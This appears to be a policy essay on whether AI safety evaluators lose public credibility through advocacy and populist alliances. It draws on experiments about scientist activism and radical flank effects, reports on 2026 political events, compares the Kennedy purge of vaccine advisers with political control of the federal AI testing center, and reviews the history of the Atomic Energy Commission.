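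| Proposed tax rebates for solar panels | Beall and colleagues | +0.20 |

Participants in the second experiment still trusted the activists fairly well, rating the credibility of their findings at 6.7 out of 10, compared with 8.2 for the scientists who only taught and did research. But trust in the activists' research field fell by a quarter of a standard deviation, and it fell more among people who trusted science less to begin with. Each participant read about both kinds of scientist, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

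*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) seems to contradict this. In an experiment with 2,856 Americans, a scientist who joined a climate protest lost no credibility compared with one who had publicly endorsed it, even when the protest involved civil disobedience. But Thürmer and colleagues point out that both scientists had already taken a side. The scientist's participation also didn't increase support for the activists or their policy.

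Zhang explains the differences with climate scientist Simon Donner's scale, which runs from stating facts, through recommending policies, to promoting political tactics such as voting for someone. The further along the scale scientists go, the more they risk their credibility. This fits the results for the endorsement and the protests, but not for Dr. Wilson, who sometimes gained credibility by recommending something. People found him more credible when they thought he wanted to serve the public, and the flu-shot law made him seem less public-spirited. AI evaluators therefore probably risk little by recommending independent testing before release, which is already very popular.

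### Criticizing a company

None of these experiments isolates the effect of criticizing a company. The scientists in the second Thürmer experiment protested against companies, but they also broke the law, and people may have objected mainly to the lawbreaking. Criticizing an AI company should damage experts' credibility less than endorsing a candidate, because both parties' voters distrust large technology companies. But such criticism could still become partisan. The 2017 March for Science endorsed no candidate, yet a survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite found that the march improved liberals' attitudes toward scientists and worsened conservatives'.

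Companies and their allies can also attack experts who criticize them, whatever the public thinks. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). Much of the backlash came from accounts with ties to the industry, and it soon spread to METR, although Coxon didn't work there.

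An evaluator can criticize a company without joining a campaign against it, for example by reporting that the company's monitoring failed a test. Populists can then quote the finding. An evaluator who appears at a rally for a group that spends money to defeat candidates takes a different risk. Nearly all the candidates the populist AI groups opposed in 2026 were Republicans, so many Republican voters would reasonably see the appearance as close to an endorsement.

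### When radicals help moderates

Experts may also lose or gain trust because of campaigners they have never met. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's most extreme groups affect support for its moderate ones. He studied donations to seven American civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970 and found that moderate groups benefited when radical action was at its height, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine sympathetic to disruptive protest. But a historical study like this can't easily show whether the radical action caused the benefit, since radicals may turn to extreme tactics because moderates are getting all the support.

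Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem with two experiments on a total of 2,772 Americans. In the climate experiment, people first read about a group that either held peaceful marches or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. They then read about a moderate group, described the same way each time. Support for the moderate group averaged 69 out of 100 after the peaceful group and 73 after the violent one. An experiment on animal rights groups found a similar gain, about 0.14 standard deviations. In both experiments, the radical group lost far more support than the moderate group gained.

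Only radical tactics produced the effect. A group that marched peacefully but demanded an end to all fossil fuel use within a year did not help the moderates. If the same is true of AI, a peaceful group that demands a permanent ban on superintelligence won't make a proposal for mandatory testing look more reasonable.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) polled people in Britain just before and after a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for climate campaigns, so it has an interest in the result. Other news could also have contributed to the rise.

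A larger French experiment, with 8,001 participants, found no benefit for moderates. According to *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, reading about extreme protests also made people less willing to support climate policies such as a carbon tax. Smaller studies in Australia and Britain, reported by Anthropocene Magazine (2025), found that extreme tactics hurt the activists but not the wider cause. Moderates therefore can't count on a radical flank to help them, and any help is likely to be small.

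The benefit also depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart. In the American experiments, participants read about two unconnected organizations with different names. Real opponents have an incentive to convince people that the groups are really one. If they succeed, Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink or even become a loss.

### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

Attackers targeted the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a Molotov cocktail on 10 April 2026 and with gunfire within three days. Nobody was hurt. Authorities said hatred of AI motivated the first attack, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, OPB reported in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

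The suspect's writings combined fear of catastrophe with populism. *AI populism's warning shots* quotes an online essay in which he warned about existential risk and wrote that AI executives were "almost nothing like you" and gambling with people's lives. He had also joined a public chat server run by PauseAI.

PauseAI immediately condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the suspect had posted 34 messages in about two years, none of them an explicit call to violence, and had never had a role in the group. It argues that organized, peaceful protest gives frightened people something better to do than act alone. The Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack, and Fortune (2026) quotes its president as saying that violence has "no place" in the conversation about AI.

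The attacks were a hard test of whether people can tell AI groups apart. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes two groups with similar names and very different rules. Holly Elmore, head of PauseAI's American branch, had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in protests. Stop AI says it is also nonviolent. It says the suspect asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and was told it would. Reporters questioned both groups about him although he belonged to neither, and some commentators called him a PauseAI activist.

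Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, replied that campaigning for regulation is clearly different from trying to destroy technology, and that ignoring people's concerns can also feed extremism. If Weiss-Blatt's view spreads, it could hurt the credibility of experts who have never protested, because many of them also think extinction is possible.

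### Whether protest discredits expert advocacy

Leicht predicted this problem seven months before the attacks. He accepts that radical groups can help moderates when the public sees the two as distinct, but doubts this will happen in AI safety. He argues that most people know little about the field, so whatever a protest movement does will shape their view of it. He expects opponents to blame everyone who works on AI safety for the movement's worst moments, and shared funders to make the connection easy to draw.

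He was right about the funders. Goldman reports that the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, and the institute also does expert work, including grading AI companies on safety. The confusion after the attacks also supports him, but it doesn't show that people came to trust the experts less.

Navigator Research's polls are indirect evidence that there was no large, lasting backlash against the whole cause. Support for more AI regulation was higher in October 2026 than before the attacks, and independent experts were the most popular choice to regulate AI. But the polls could have missed a smaller loss of trust in particular experts. To detect one, pollsters would need to ask the same people about evaluators before and after a major protest, and also whether they think evaluators and protesters belong to the same movement.

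METR stayed away from protests, but critics still attacked it in September 2026, mainly for its ties to AI companies and their investors. An expert who avoids activists to look respectable may end up looking closer to the industry.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, three weeks after Anthropic filed to go public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The center is a nonprofit that researches AI risk and campaigns on it. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organizers also criticize Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause development. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signers ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included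 the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The statement looks less risky than Nature's endorsement. It opposes a company rather than a candidate, and its signers disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy. That makes it hard to dismiss as the work of one political camp, though the signers may want opposite remedies. Judging by the Verasight poll, many people also had no settled view of Anthropic to defend.

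The statement could still confuse people who had heard METR's view that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low. The two positions are compatible, because METR was judging particular models and the statement is about how the company behaves. But a voter who hears "low risk" from one group of experts and "not safe" from another could easily conclude that experts say whatever suits them.

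The statement probably hurts the center's credibility most when it publishes measurements. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a dashboard for tracking AI models. If the center now gives a Claude model a poor safety score, Anthropic can say the center had already made up its mind. A good score would be more convincing than before, because nobody could accuse the center of favoring Anthropic.

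### Advocates, advisers and measurers

Experts can take part in AI politics as advocates, advisers or measurers. Advocates try to win support for a policy. Advisers explain to politicians what different policies would do. Measurers, such as METR, test what AI systems can do and whether companies' safeguards work.

Advocates can share a platform with populists without losing much credibility, because people already expect them to take sides. They should still worry about which party the platform belongs to, since an evaluation law will need votes from both parties.

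Advisers can work with populists and keep their credibility as long as they would give the same advice to anyone. Populist politicians need this help, because a senator who is angry at AI companies may not know how to write a testing requirement that the companies can't evade. The German surveys that Bromme and colleagues analyzed suggest that the public wants experts in this role. Advising Hawley and Blumenthal on their bill, which has a sponsor from each party, should do very little damage to an adviser's credibility, while helping a campaign write attack ads would do much more.

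Joining a campaign is riskiest for experts who measure AI systems, because their work is useful only if people who disagree about policy accept the same results. They can testify to Congress, publish findings that embarrass a company and let anyone quote them. But they should probably not sign statements about whether a company is good or bad, and certainly not endorse candidates.

Some organizations do more than one of these jobs. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a pause, funds PauseAI and grades companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that release their models openly, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Outsiders can check that objection against the method. A company could also object that the institute's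 campaigning had influenced the grades, which readers would find harder to judge. Moving the grading to a separate organization with its own funders would remove most of this problem, but that organization would need to find the funders.

### The cost of staying silent

Experts who stay out of politics can lose credibility too. *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* argues that the risk may be just as high for scientists who don't speak up, especially when they think a threat is extreme. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, publishes the result in a technical report and says nothing when the company releases the model anyway. People could reasonably conclude that the evaluator doesn't believe its own finding or is afraid of losing access to the company. The second conclusion would be especially damaging for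 an organization already suspected of being too close to the industry.

There is less experimental evidence that advocacy can help an expert's credibility than that it can hurt it. The best support comes from Dr. Wilson, who was sometimes more credible when he recommended a solution than when he only described the danger. But his mild proposals were for things like weather alerts, which are much less controversial than an evaluator's call to stop an AI release. Exaggeration can also lead to accusations of crying wolf, according to the same article on environmental scientists.

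Evaluators can reduce both risks by saying in advance which test results would lead them to oppose a release. If a model later produces those results, an evaluator can object publicly without seeming to have joined a campaign, because it set the rule before it knew which company's model would fail. The evaluator would also find it harder to stay quiet to protect its access, since anyone could compare the results with the rule.

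## How distrust of drug companies became political control of health agencies

Distrust of drug companies helped bring to power a US health secretary who dismissed the government's vaccine advisers for being too close to industry. Fifteen months later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that recommends vaccines, had almost stopped recommending any. American vaccine policy is the hardest case for optimists about anti-corporate politics, who expect people who distrust an industry to want stronger expert oversight of it. Federal AI testing has also come under political control, though anti-corporate voters had much less to do with it.

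### From distrust of drug companies to distrust of vaccines

In *The effects of anti-vaccine conspiracy theories on vaccination intentions* (2014), the psychologists Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas tested whether suspicion can put people off vaccines. Some of their 188 participants read an article alleging a profitable cover-up of vaccine harms, and were then less willing to vaccinate an imaginary child than those who had read a rebuttal or nothing. Part of the effect came from increased mistrust of authorities. But a conspiracy theory is much stronger than ordinary dislike of drug companies, and the experiment measured only what people said they would do.

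*"You don't trust a government vaccine"* (Jamison, Quinn and Freimuth, 2019) reports on interviews about flu vaccines with 119 adults, mostly in Maryland and Washington, D.C. Most participants distrusted drug companies because of the profit motive, but they differed about the government. White participants tended to trust its motives but doubt its competence, while Black participants were more likely to doubt its motives.

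The link with populism also appears in national figures. Jonathan Kennedy, a public health researcher, compared 14 Western European countries in *Populist politics and vaccine hesitancy in Western Europe* (2019). Countries where populist parties won more votes tended to have a larger share of people who thought vaccines were unimportant. The correlation was strong, at about 0.79, but it comes from only 14 countries and can't show whether the populist voters were the ones who doubted vaccines.

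Most people who distrust drug companies still vaccinate their children. In 2023 only 18% of Americans told Gallup they had a positive view of the pharmaceutical industry, yet more than nine in ten kindergartners had received their measles shots. School vaccine requirements explain some of this, so high vaccination rates don't prove that parents trust the CDC. Still, distrust of the companies was widespread for years without wrecking the health agencies, and it did far more damage once someone who shared it was running them.

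### The charge that industry had captured the agencies

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer who had campaigned against vaccines for years, argued that drug companies controlled the agencies that were supposed to regulate them. He could point to some real problems. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves vaccines, gets nearly half its budget from fees that companies pay. In the late 1990s, the vaccine committee of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) backed a rotavirus vaccine that turned out to cause a dangerous bowel obstruction in some infants. A congressional investigation later found that four of the eight advisers who voted on the vaccine's guidelines had financial ties to companies working on rotavirus vaccines.

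The system also corrected itself in the same episode. The CDC's monitoring detected the problem, and the committee withdrew its recommendation within about a year. Whether people remembered the withdrawal or the advisers' ties would depend on whether they already trusted the agencies or believed industry had captured them.

Kennedy ran for president in 2024, then dropped out and endorsed Donald Trump, who chose him to lead the Department of Health and Human Services. The department includes the CDC and the FDA. The Senate confirmed him 52 to 48 in February 2025. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor whose support he needed, said Kennedy had promised to keep the vaccine committee's recommendations unchanged.

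On 9 June 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that restoring public confidence in vaccine science required removing every member.

### What the advisers' conflicts were

At his confirmation hearing, Kennedy had said that about 97% of the committee's members had conflicts of interest. The number comes from a 2009 report by his department's inspector general, which found that 97% of the disclosure forms from advisers on 17 CDC committees in 2007 had at least one omission. An omission can be as minor as a blank section, so the number doesn't measure how many advisers had conflicts.

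The inspector general found a serious failure by the CDC, which had not identified or resolved potential conflicts of interest for 64% of the advisers. But the disclosure forms in that review were 18 years old when Kennedy dismissed the committee. In an August 2025 research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported that the share of committee members who disclosed a conflict fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The remaining conflicts were mostly research funding, and very few members had personal income from vaccine makers.

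These figures depend on members reporting their own ties, so they may omit some. The committee's rules barred members from working for a vaccine maker and required those with a declared conflict to abstain from the relevant votes. On the available evidence, conflicts of interest were far less common on the committee in 2025 than when its critics first complained, and Kennedy dismissed the members without showing that any of them had cast an improper vote.

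Two of the replacements, Martin Kulldorff and Robert Malone, had a different kind of conflict of interest, having been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Kennedy himself stood to earn fees from a law firm suing Merck until, under pressure from senators, he agreed to pass that interest to a son. He treated money from drug companies as disqualifying but not money from people suing them, although both can bias the people who receive it.

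### From the dismissals to the halt

The table lists the main events after Kennedy dismissed the committee.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kennedy named eight new members, one of whom soon withdrew |
| August 2025 | The White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, within a month of her confirmation |
| September 2025 | The new committee voted against a combined vaccine for children under four |
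| December 2025 | It voted to end the advice that every newborn should get a hepatitis B shot |
| January 2026 | The CDC cut the number of diseases it wants every child vaccinated against from 17 to 11 |
| March 2026 | A federal judge suspended most of Kennedy's appointments and the new committee's votes |
| September 2026 | The CDC's vaccine decisions were at a standstill |

Monarez told senators that Kennedy had ordered her to approve the committee's recommendations before seeing them, which he denied. If her account is right, the new advisers were less independent than the old ones, because approval no longer depended on anyone at the CDC judging their advice.

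The September vote was on a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The committee also postponed its hepatitis B vote at that meeting, according to Lee (2025) in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over the changes and won the March ruling. The committee then got a new charter, and critics quoted in CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* feared it would help Kennedy limit vaccines further.

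By September 2026 the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had "ground to a halt", according to *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026). The FDA had recently approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, but the CDC is responsible for telling doctors how to use new vaccines. The halt is bad for people who want vaccines, and it should also bother people who distrust drug companies, because a committee that makes no decisions can't warn anyone about a bad vaccine.

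The committee was still in disarray in November. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), from the professional society for infectious disease doctors, quoted advice to "rely on other sources" to check what the CDC publishes. Doctors have other sources, including the American Academy of Pediatrics' own vaccine schedule and the joint recommendations that several groups of states have begun to issue. These groups can make their own recommendations because most of the evidence on vaccines is in published studies that anyone with the right training can read.

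### Whether the purge restored trust

KFF, a health policy research group, has repeatedly asked Americans whether they trust the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines. The share who trusted it at least a fair amount fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in September 2025, three months after the dismissals, and to 47% by January 2026.

Nearly all of the loss was among Democrats. More than eight in ten trusted the CDC on vaccines in 2023, but that fell to 64% in September 2025 and 55% in January 2026. Republicans had lost confidence in scientists during the pandemic and were the obvious people to win back, but only about four in ten trusted the CDC in January 2026, the same as in 2023. The gap between the parties shrank from more than 40 points to 12 only because Democrats' trust fell.

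The polls can't isolate the effect of the dismissals, because much else changed at the CDC in the same months. Party is also an imperfect stand-in for criticism of vaccines. The most committed vaccine skeptics may have gained trust in the agency while other Republicans lost it, leaving the party's average unchanged. But Kennedy had promised to restore public confidence, and the purge did not do so.

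One explanation is that the critics had different complaints. Removing advisers with industry ties could satisfy people who worried only about money, but it would do little for a parent who thought vaccines were dangerous, since the CDC still recommended most of them. Democrats who had trusted the old committee also had a good reason to trust the new one less. Some of the trust was therefore probably lost because the agency had become less trustworthy.

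### What populist governments do to independent agencies

Research on other populist governments suggests that Kennedy's conduct isn't peculiar to him or to vaccines. *A Costly Commitment* (Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, 2024) uses data from more than 8,000 Italian municipalities over more than 20 years to compare towns where a populist candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. Such towns should be alike in most other ways, so later differences between them probably result from who won.

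Populist mayors replaced more of their senior officials, mostly by forcing them out, and the share of officials with postgraduate degrees dropped sharply. More public contracts also went over budget. Bellodi and colleagues attribute this to the promises populists make. Voters who distrust politicians prefer simple, unconditional promises because they can easily check whether the winner kept them. Promises to close every data center or to get drug money out of the CDC are simple and unconditional, unlike a promise to follow the results of careful tests. A populist who has made such a promise then has a reason to remove experts who point out that it is unaffordable or unworkable.

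Central banks are the best-studied independent agencies, because governments often want lower interest rates than the bank thinks safe. Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) collected reports of such pressure at 118 banks from 2010 to 2018. Even banks with strong legal independence faced pressure. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* (Gavin and Manger, 2023) used similar evidence and found that populist governments are especially likely to pressure central banks. They can do so without changing the law, by attacking the bank in public or replacing its governor.

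In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 while demanding lower interest rates. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Ordinary Turks could see the result in shop prices, and investors could see it sooner in the value of the currency. Such feedback limits what a government can do to a central bank. Feedback on vaccine policy is slower, since outbreaks may come years after vaccination falls. Because a skipped test leaves no visible trace, there may be no feedback on AI testing until something goes badly wrong.

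### Political control of the federal AI testing center

In 2026 the Trump administration took much closer control of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small Commerce Department body that tests AI models for the federal government. The Biden administration had founded it as the AI Safety Institute.

The center's first problem was its leadership. In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center and then dropped him. The department said only that it had decided to go in another direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, said the *Washington Post* had reported that he was dropped because the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according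 to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

It is fair to ask whether someone who will test an AI company's models has worked for that company. The usual remedy is to keep the person out of decisions about the former employer. Dropping a director altogether because of one past employer looks different when the government is in a dispute with that employer. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put export controls on Anthropic in June, which ultimately led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models.

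The center also lost much of its public role. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that the center announced new agreements to test companies' models and was soon told to take the announcement down. An executive order in June gave the work on advanced models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, and didn't mention the center. The order asks these agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access up to 30 days before a release.

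Some of this is reasonable. A detailed public account of how well a model can attack a power grid would help attackers, and the National Security Agency knows a lot about hacking. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published even the voluntary framework, which it finalized in August. The public can't judge whether the tests are strict without knowing what the companies agreed to.

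By autumn the White House was managing the center more directly. In the spring, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, later described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

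It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September, Trump had signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the start of a new era.

These changes match the pattern in *Democratic Backsliding, Populism, and Public Administration* (Bauer and Becker, 2020), which lists five things populist governments try to change in a bureaucracy: its structure, resources, staff, working norms and accountability to outsiders. At the AI center, the structure, staff and accountability changed within about eight months. The vaccine committee changed faster and more publicly, but both bodies ended up producing less that outsiders could use.

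### The Super Intelligence Force and the attacks on safety advocates

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI policy. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other senior officials, who answer to Trump and his chief of staff. One of the three, Scott Kupor, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders back the industry's main political group.

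The force followed the accord in which AI companies accepted voluntary safety controls, which Trump called "self-policing and morally binding". The force is supposed to work with consumers, religious groups and public-interest organizations as well as companies. These duties do not include testing models. The announcement did not attack AI safety advocates, although people close to the administration had been attacking them for a year.

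In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Accounts with White House ties were also among the most active in the online campaign against METR and other safety groups in September 2026. Sacks borrowed the idea of capture, which anti-corporate campaigners often use, to argue for fewer rules, whereas Kennedy had used it to argue for replacing the people who made the rules. Accusers can use a claim of capture to justify nearly any change to an overseer, which is a good reason to ask what they propose to put in its place.

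### What American law allows

Neither Kennedy nor Lutnick needed a new legal power, because the health secretary appoints the vaccine committee and the AI center is part of an ordinary government department. The Supreme Court has probably ruled out one natural response, which would be for Congress to create an independent AI commission whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect.

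In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. His only stated reason was that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Since 1914 the law had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office".

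On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled six to three that this protection was unconstitutional. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The commission makes rules, enforces them and decides cases, and the Court held that all three are executive work. An AI regulator with the same powers would almost certainly fall under the same rule.

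On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, while her lawsuit continued. The majority relied on the history of the country's first national banks, which also operated independently of the president. No AI agency could claim such a history, although somebody could argue that political interference with safety tests is just as dangerous as interference with interest rates.

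Panels of outside experts are also subject to political control. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court held that the health secretary can review the recommendations of a panel on health screenings and other preventive care, and can dismiss its members at will. The decision preserved free preventive care for millions of people, but it did so by confirming the secretary's control over the experts.

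The table compares how exposed different bodies are.

| Body | Who can remove its leaders or experts | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| CDC vaccine committee | Health secretary | Lawsuits, and rival advice from doctors and states |
| Federal AI testing center | Commerce secretary and president | Support in Congress |
| A future AI commission with powers like the Federal Trade Commission's | President, at will | Support in Congress |
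| Federal Reserve | President, only for cause | The *Cook* ruling and financial markets |
| METR | Its own board | Private funding, though companies can end its access |

The democratic case for the president's power is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. A populist would add that unelected experts shouldn't be able to defy the people's choice. The Court's majority made a version of this argument about accountability. But voters can hold a president responsible for an AI agency only if they find out what the agency learned, and this agency has stopped publishing.

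*Slaughter* also leaves other questions open, including whether it affects civil service protections for ordinary staff. If those protections survive, a president could replace an AI agency's director while the people who run its tests stay, though they would still need permission to publish.

A reliable government overseer would be harder to replace for AI than for vaccines, because much of the evidence about AI models is inside the companies. When the CDC stopped giving reliable advice, pediatricians could go back to the published trials. An outside group can't take over from a government AI tester unless the companies give it access. Governments abroad offer some protection, since an American president can't dismiss the staff of the European Union's AI Office, which has legal powers over the same companies.

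### Whether anti-corporate voters are to blame

A defender of anti-corporate politics can reply that the vaccine story is a poor guide to AI, because the government and the industry are leading the attack on AI oversight. There is good evidence for this. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the June order on 21 May but canceled the ceremony hours before. According to R&D World, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had called him to argue that the 90-day review period in that version would slow American companies in their competition with China. The June order allowed at most 30 days.

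*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the delay and the softer wording support the common view that technology executives have an "astonishing sway" over the White House. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) similarly lists the administration's openness to outside interests among the reasons not to trust it with AI oversight. Anti-corporate voters lost something when the testing center went quiet, since no populist campaign had asked for that and most voters want more regulation of AI.

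The center lost to particular executives and officials, some of whom had changed their minds within weeks, rather than to the industry as a whole. OpenAI called for the center to be strengthened shortly before the June order left it out, according to Gizmodo. Republicans were also divided. In a letter that month, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina praised the research of the center's "informed experts" (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). Goldman (2026) described the administration in May as close to adopting oversight policies it had once rejected.

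The reply is right about who did the damage in 2026, but it is less reassuring about the future, because anti-corporate voters didn't dismiss the vaccine advisers either. Most Americans never asked for the dismissals, and Republican voters were on the whole friendly to private research. Kennedy had a smaller following that distrusted drug companies, and he traded its support for control of the health agencies. A president who wanted the votes of AI populists could make a similar deal with one of their leaders.

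Some people who want AI regulated would also be glad to see the current experts go. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares AI safety researchers to drone bloggers who worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones into people. Greenwood contrasts the bloggers with experienced aviation engineers who studied the real risks of drones, so the objection isn't to expertise itself. But a politician could use the same contempt to justify dismissing an AI agency's staff, even with no sensible engineers to replace them.

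Suppose a new AI commissioner took office in 2029 and dismissed everyone who had ever worked for an AI company, accepted its free tokens or shared an office with its staff. The rule would sound fair and be easy for voters to check, but it would remove many of the people who know how to test an advanced model. Some of the easiest replacements to find would be expert witnesses from lawsuits against AI companies.

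## Earlier campaigns against companies that changed their regulators

Kennedy's campaign ended in a purge of regulators, but earlier campaigns against industries changed regulators without one. Critics of nuclear power helped persuade Congress to split the agency that both promoted and regulated it. Ralph Nader's consumer movement won new safety agencies and then accused them of serving industry. In Europe, opponents of a weedkiller failed to win a ban, but the European Union opened its food safety authority's evidence to the public. The regulators kept most of their expertise in all three cases, but the effect on public trust is much less clear, even where surveys tracked it.

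This section compares the cases by what each campaign said about the experts, what reform followed, whether the experts' work got better or worse, and whether the public trusted them more afterward.

### The breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to help the new industry grow. The AEC also had to license the reactors and protect the public from them. *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (Gross, 1976) cites a legal scholar who warned by 1956 that these duties would constantly conflict.

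Outside safety advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had concerns about Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan, but the AEC withheld their report from the state's governor and from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, also attended the groundbreaking ceremony while the agency was still reviewing the license application.

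One critic compared the arrangement to letting a fox guard a henhouse. The AEC did separate its regulatory staff from its researchers, but the same five commissioners controlled both. A person could accept this criticism without thinking anyone at the AEC was dishonest. Tarlock, Tippy and Francis, whom Gross quotes, made a more personal criticism, describing a "complex web of shared values, friendships and consultantships" around the commissioners, much like the complaints about METR.

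Critics also had a legal right that METR's critics lack, because anyone with an interest in a proposed reactor could join its licensing hearing, offer evidence and cross-examine witnesses. Gross describes citizens using the hearings to "un-capture" the AEC by making its staff explain their reasoning. Many of these citizens still thought the hearings came too late, because the staff had usually resolved its disagreements with the company beforehand. A government survey of 28 planned reactors attributed nine plant-months of delay to legal challenges and 84 to poor labor productivity, though some people blamed the citizens for delays.

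The critics' best evidence came from the AEC's own tests. If a large pipe broke, a reactor's emergency cooling system was supposed to flood the core with water to keep it from melting. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested this on a model with a core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the water out of the core, and about 90% of the water escaped through the break.

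The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result didn't prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the tests secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. The AEC then rushed out temporary safety rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the rules vague and meaningless. Scientists at the AEC's national laboratories shared some of the group's doubts.

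The AEC's public hearings on the rules took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. They led to small but important changes and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed. According to the NRC's history, the AEC lost credibility because it acted hastily and didn't admit the problem frankly. The NRC has an interest in looking better than its predecessor, but the explanation fits the German surveys in which people mostly tolerated disagreement between scientists.

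The movement's experts were not always right. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC-funded laboratory, estimated that the permitted level of radiation would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it, and later raised the figure to 32,000. Most radiation specialists agreed with the AEC that the real risk was far smaller, because the limit applied to someone standing at a plant's boundary all day, every day. But the critics were right about nuclear waste. The AEC announced plans to bury it in a Kansas salt mine without having studied the geology thoroughly, and in 1972 the objections of the state's geologist and other scientists proved well founded.

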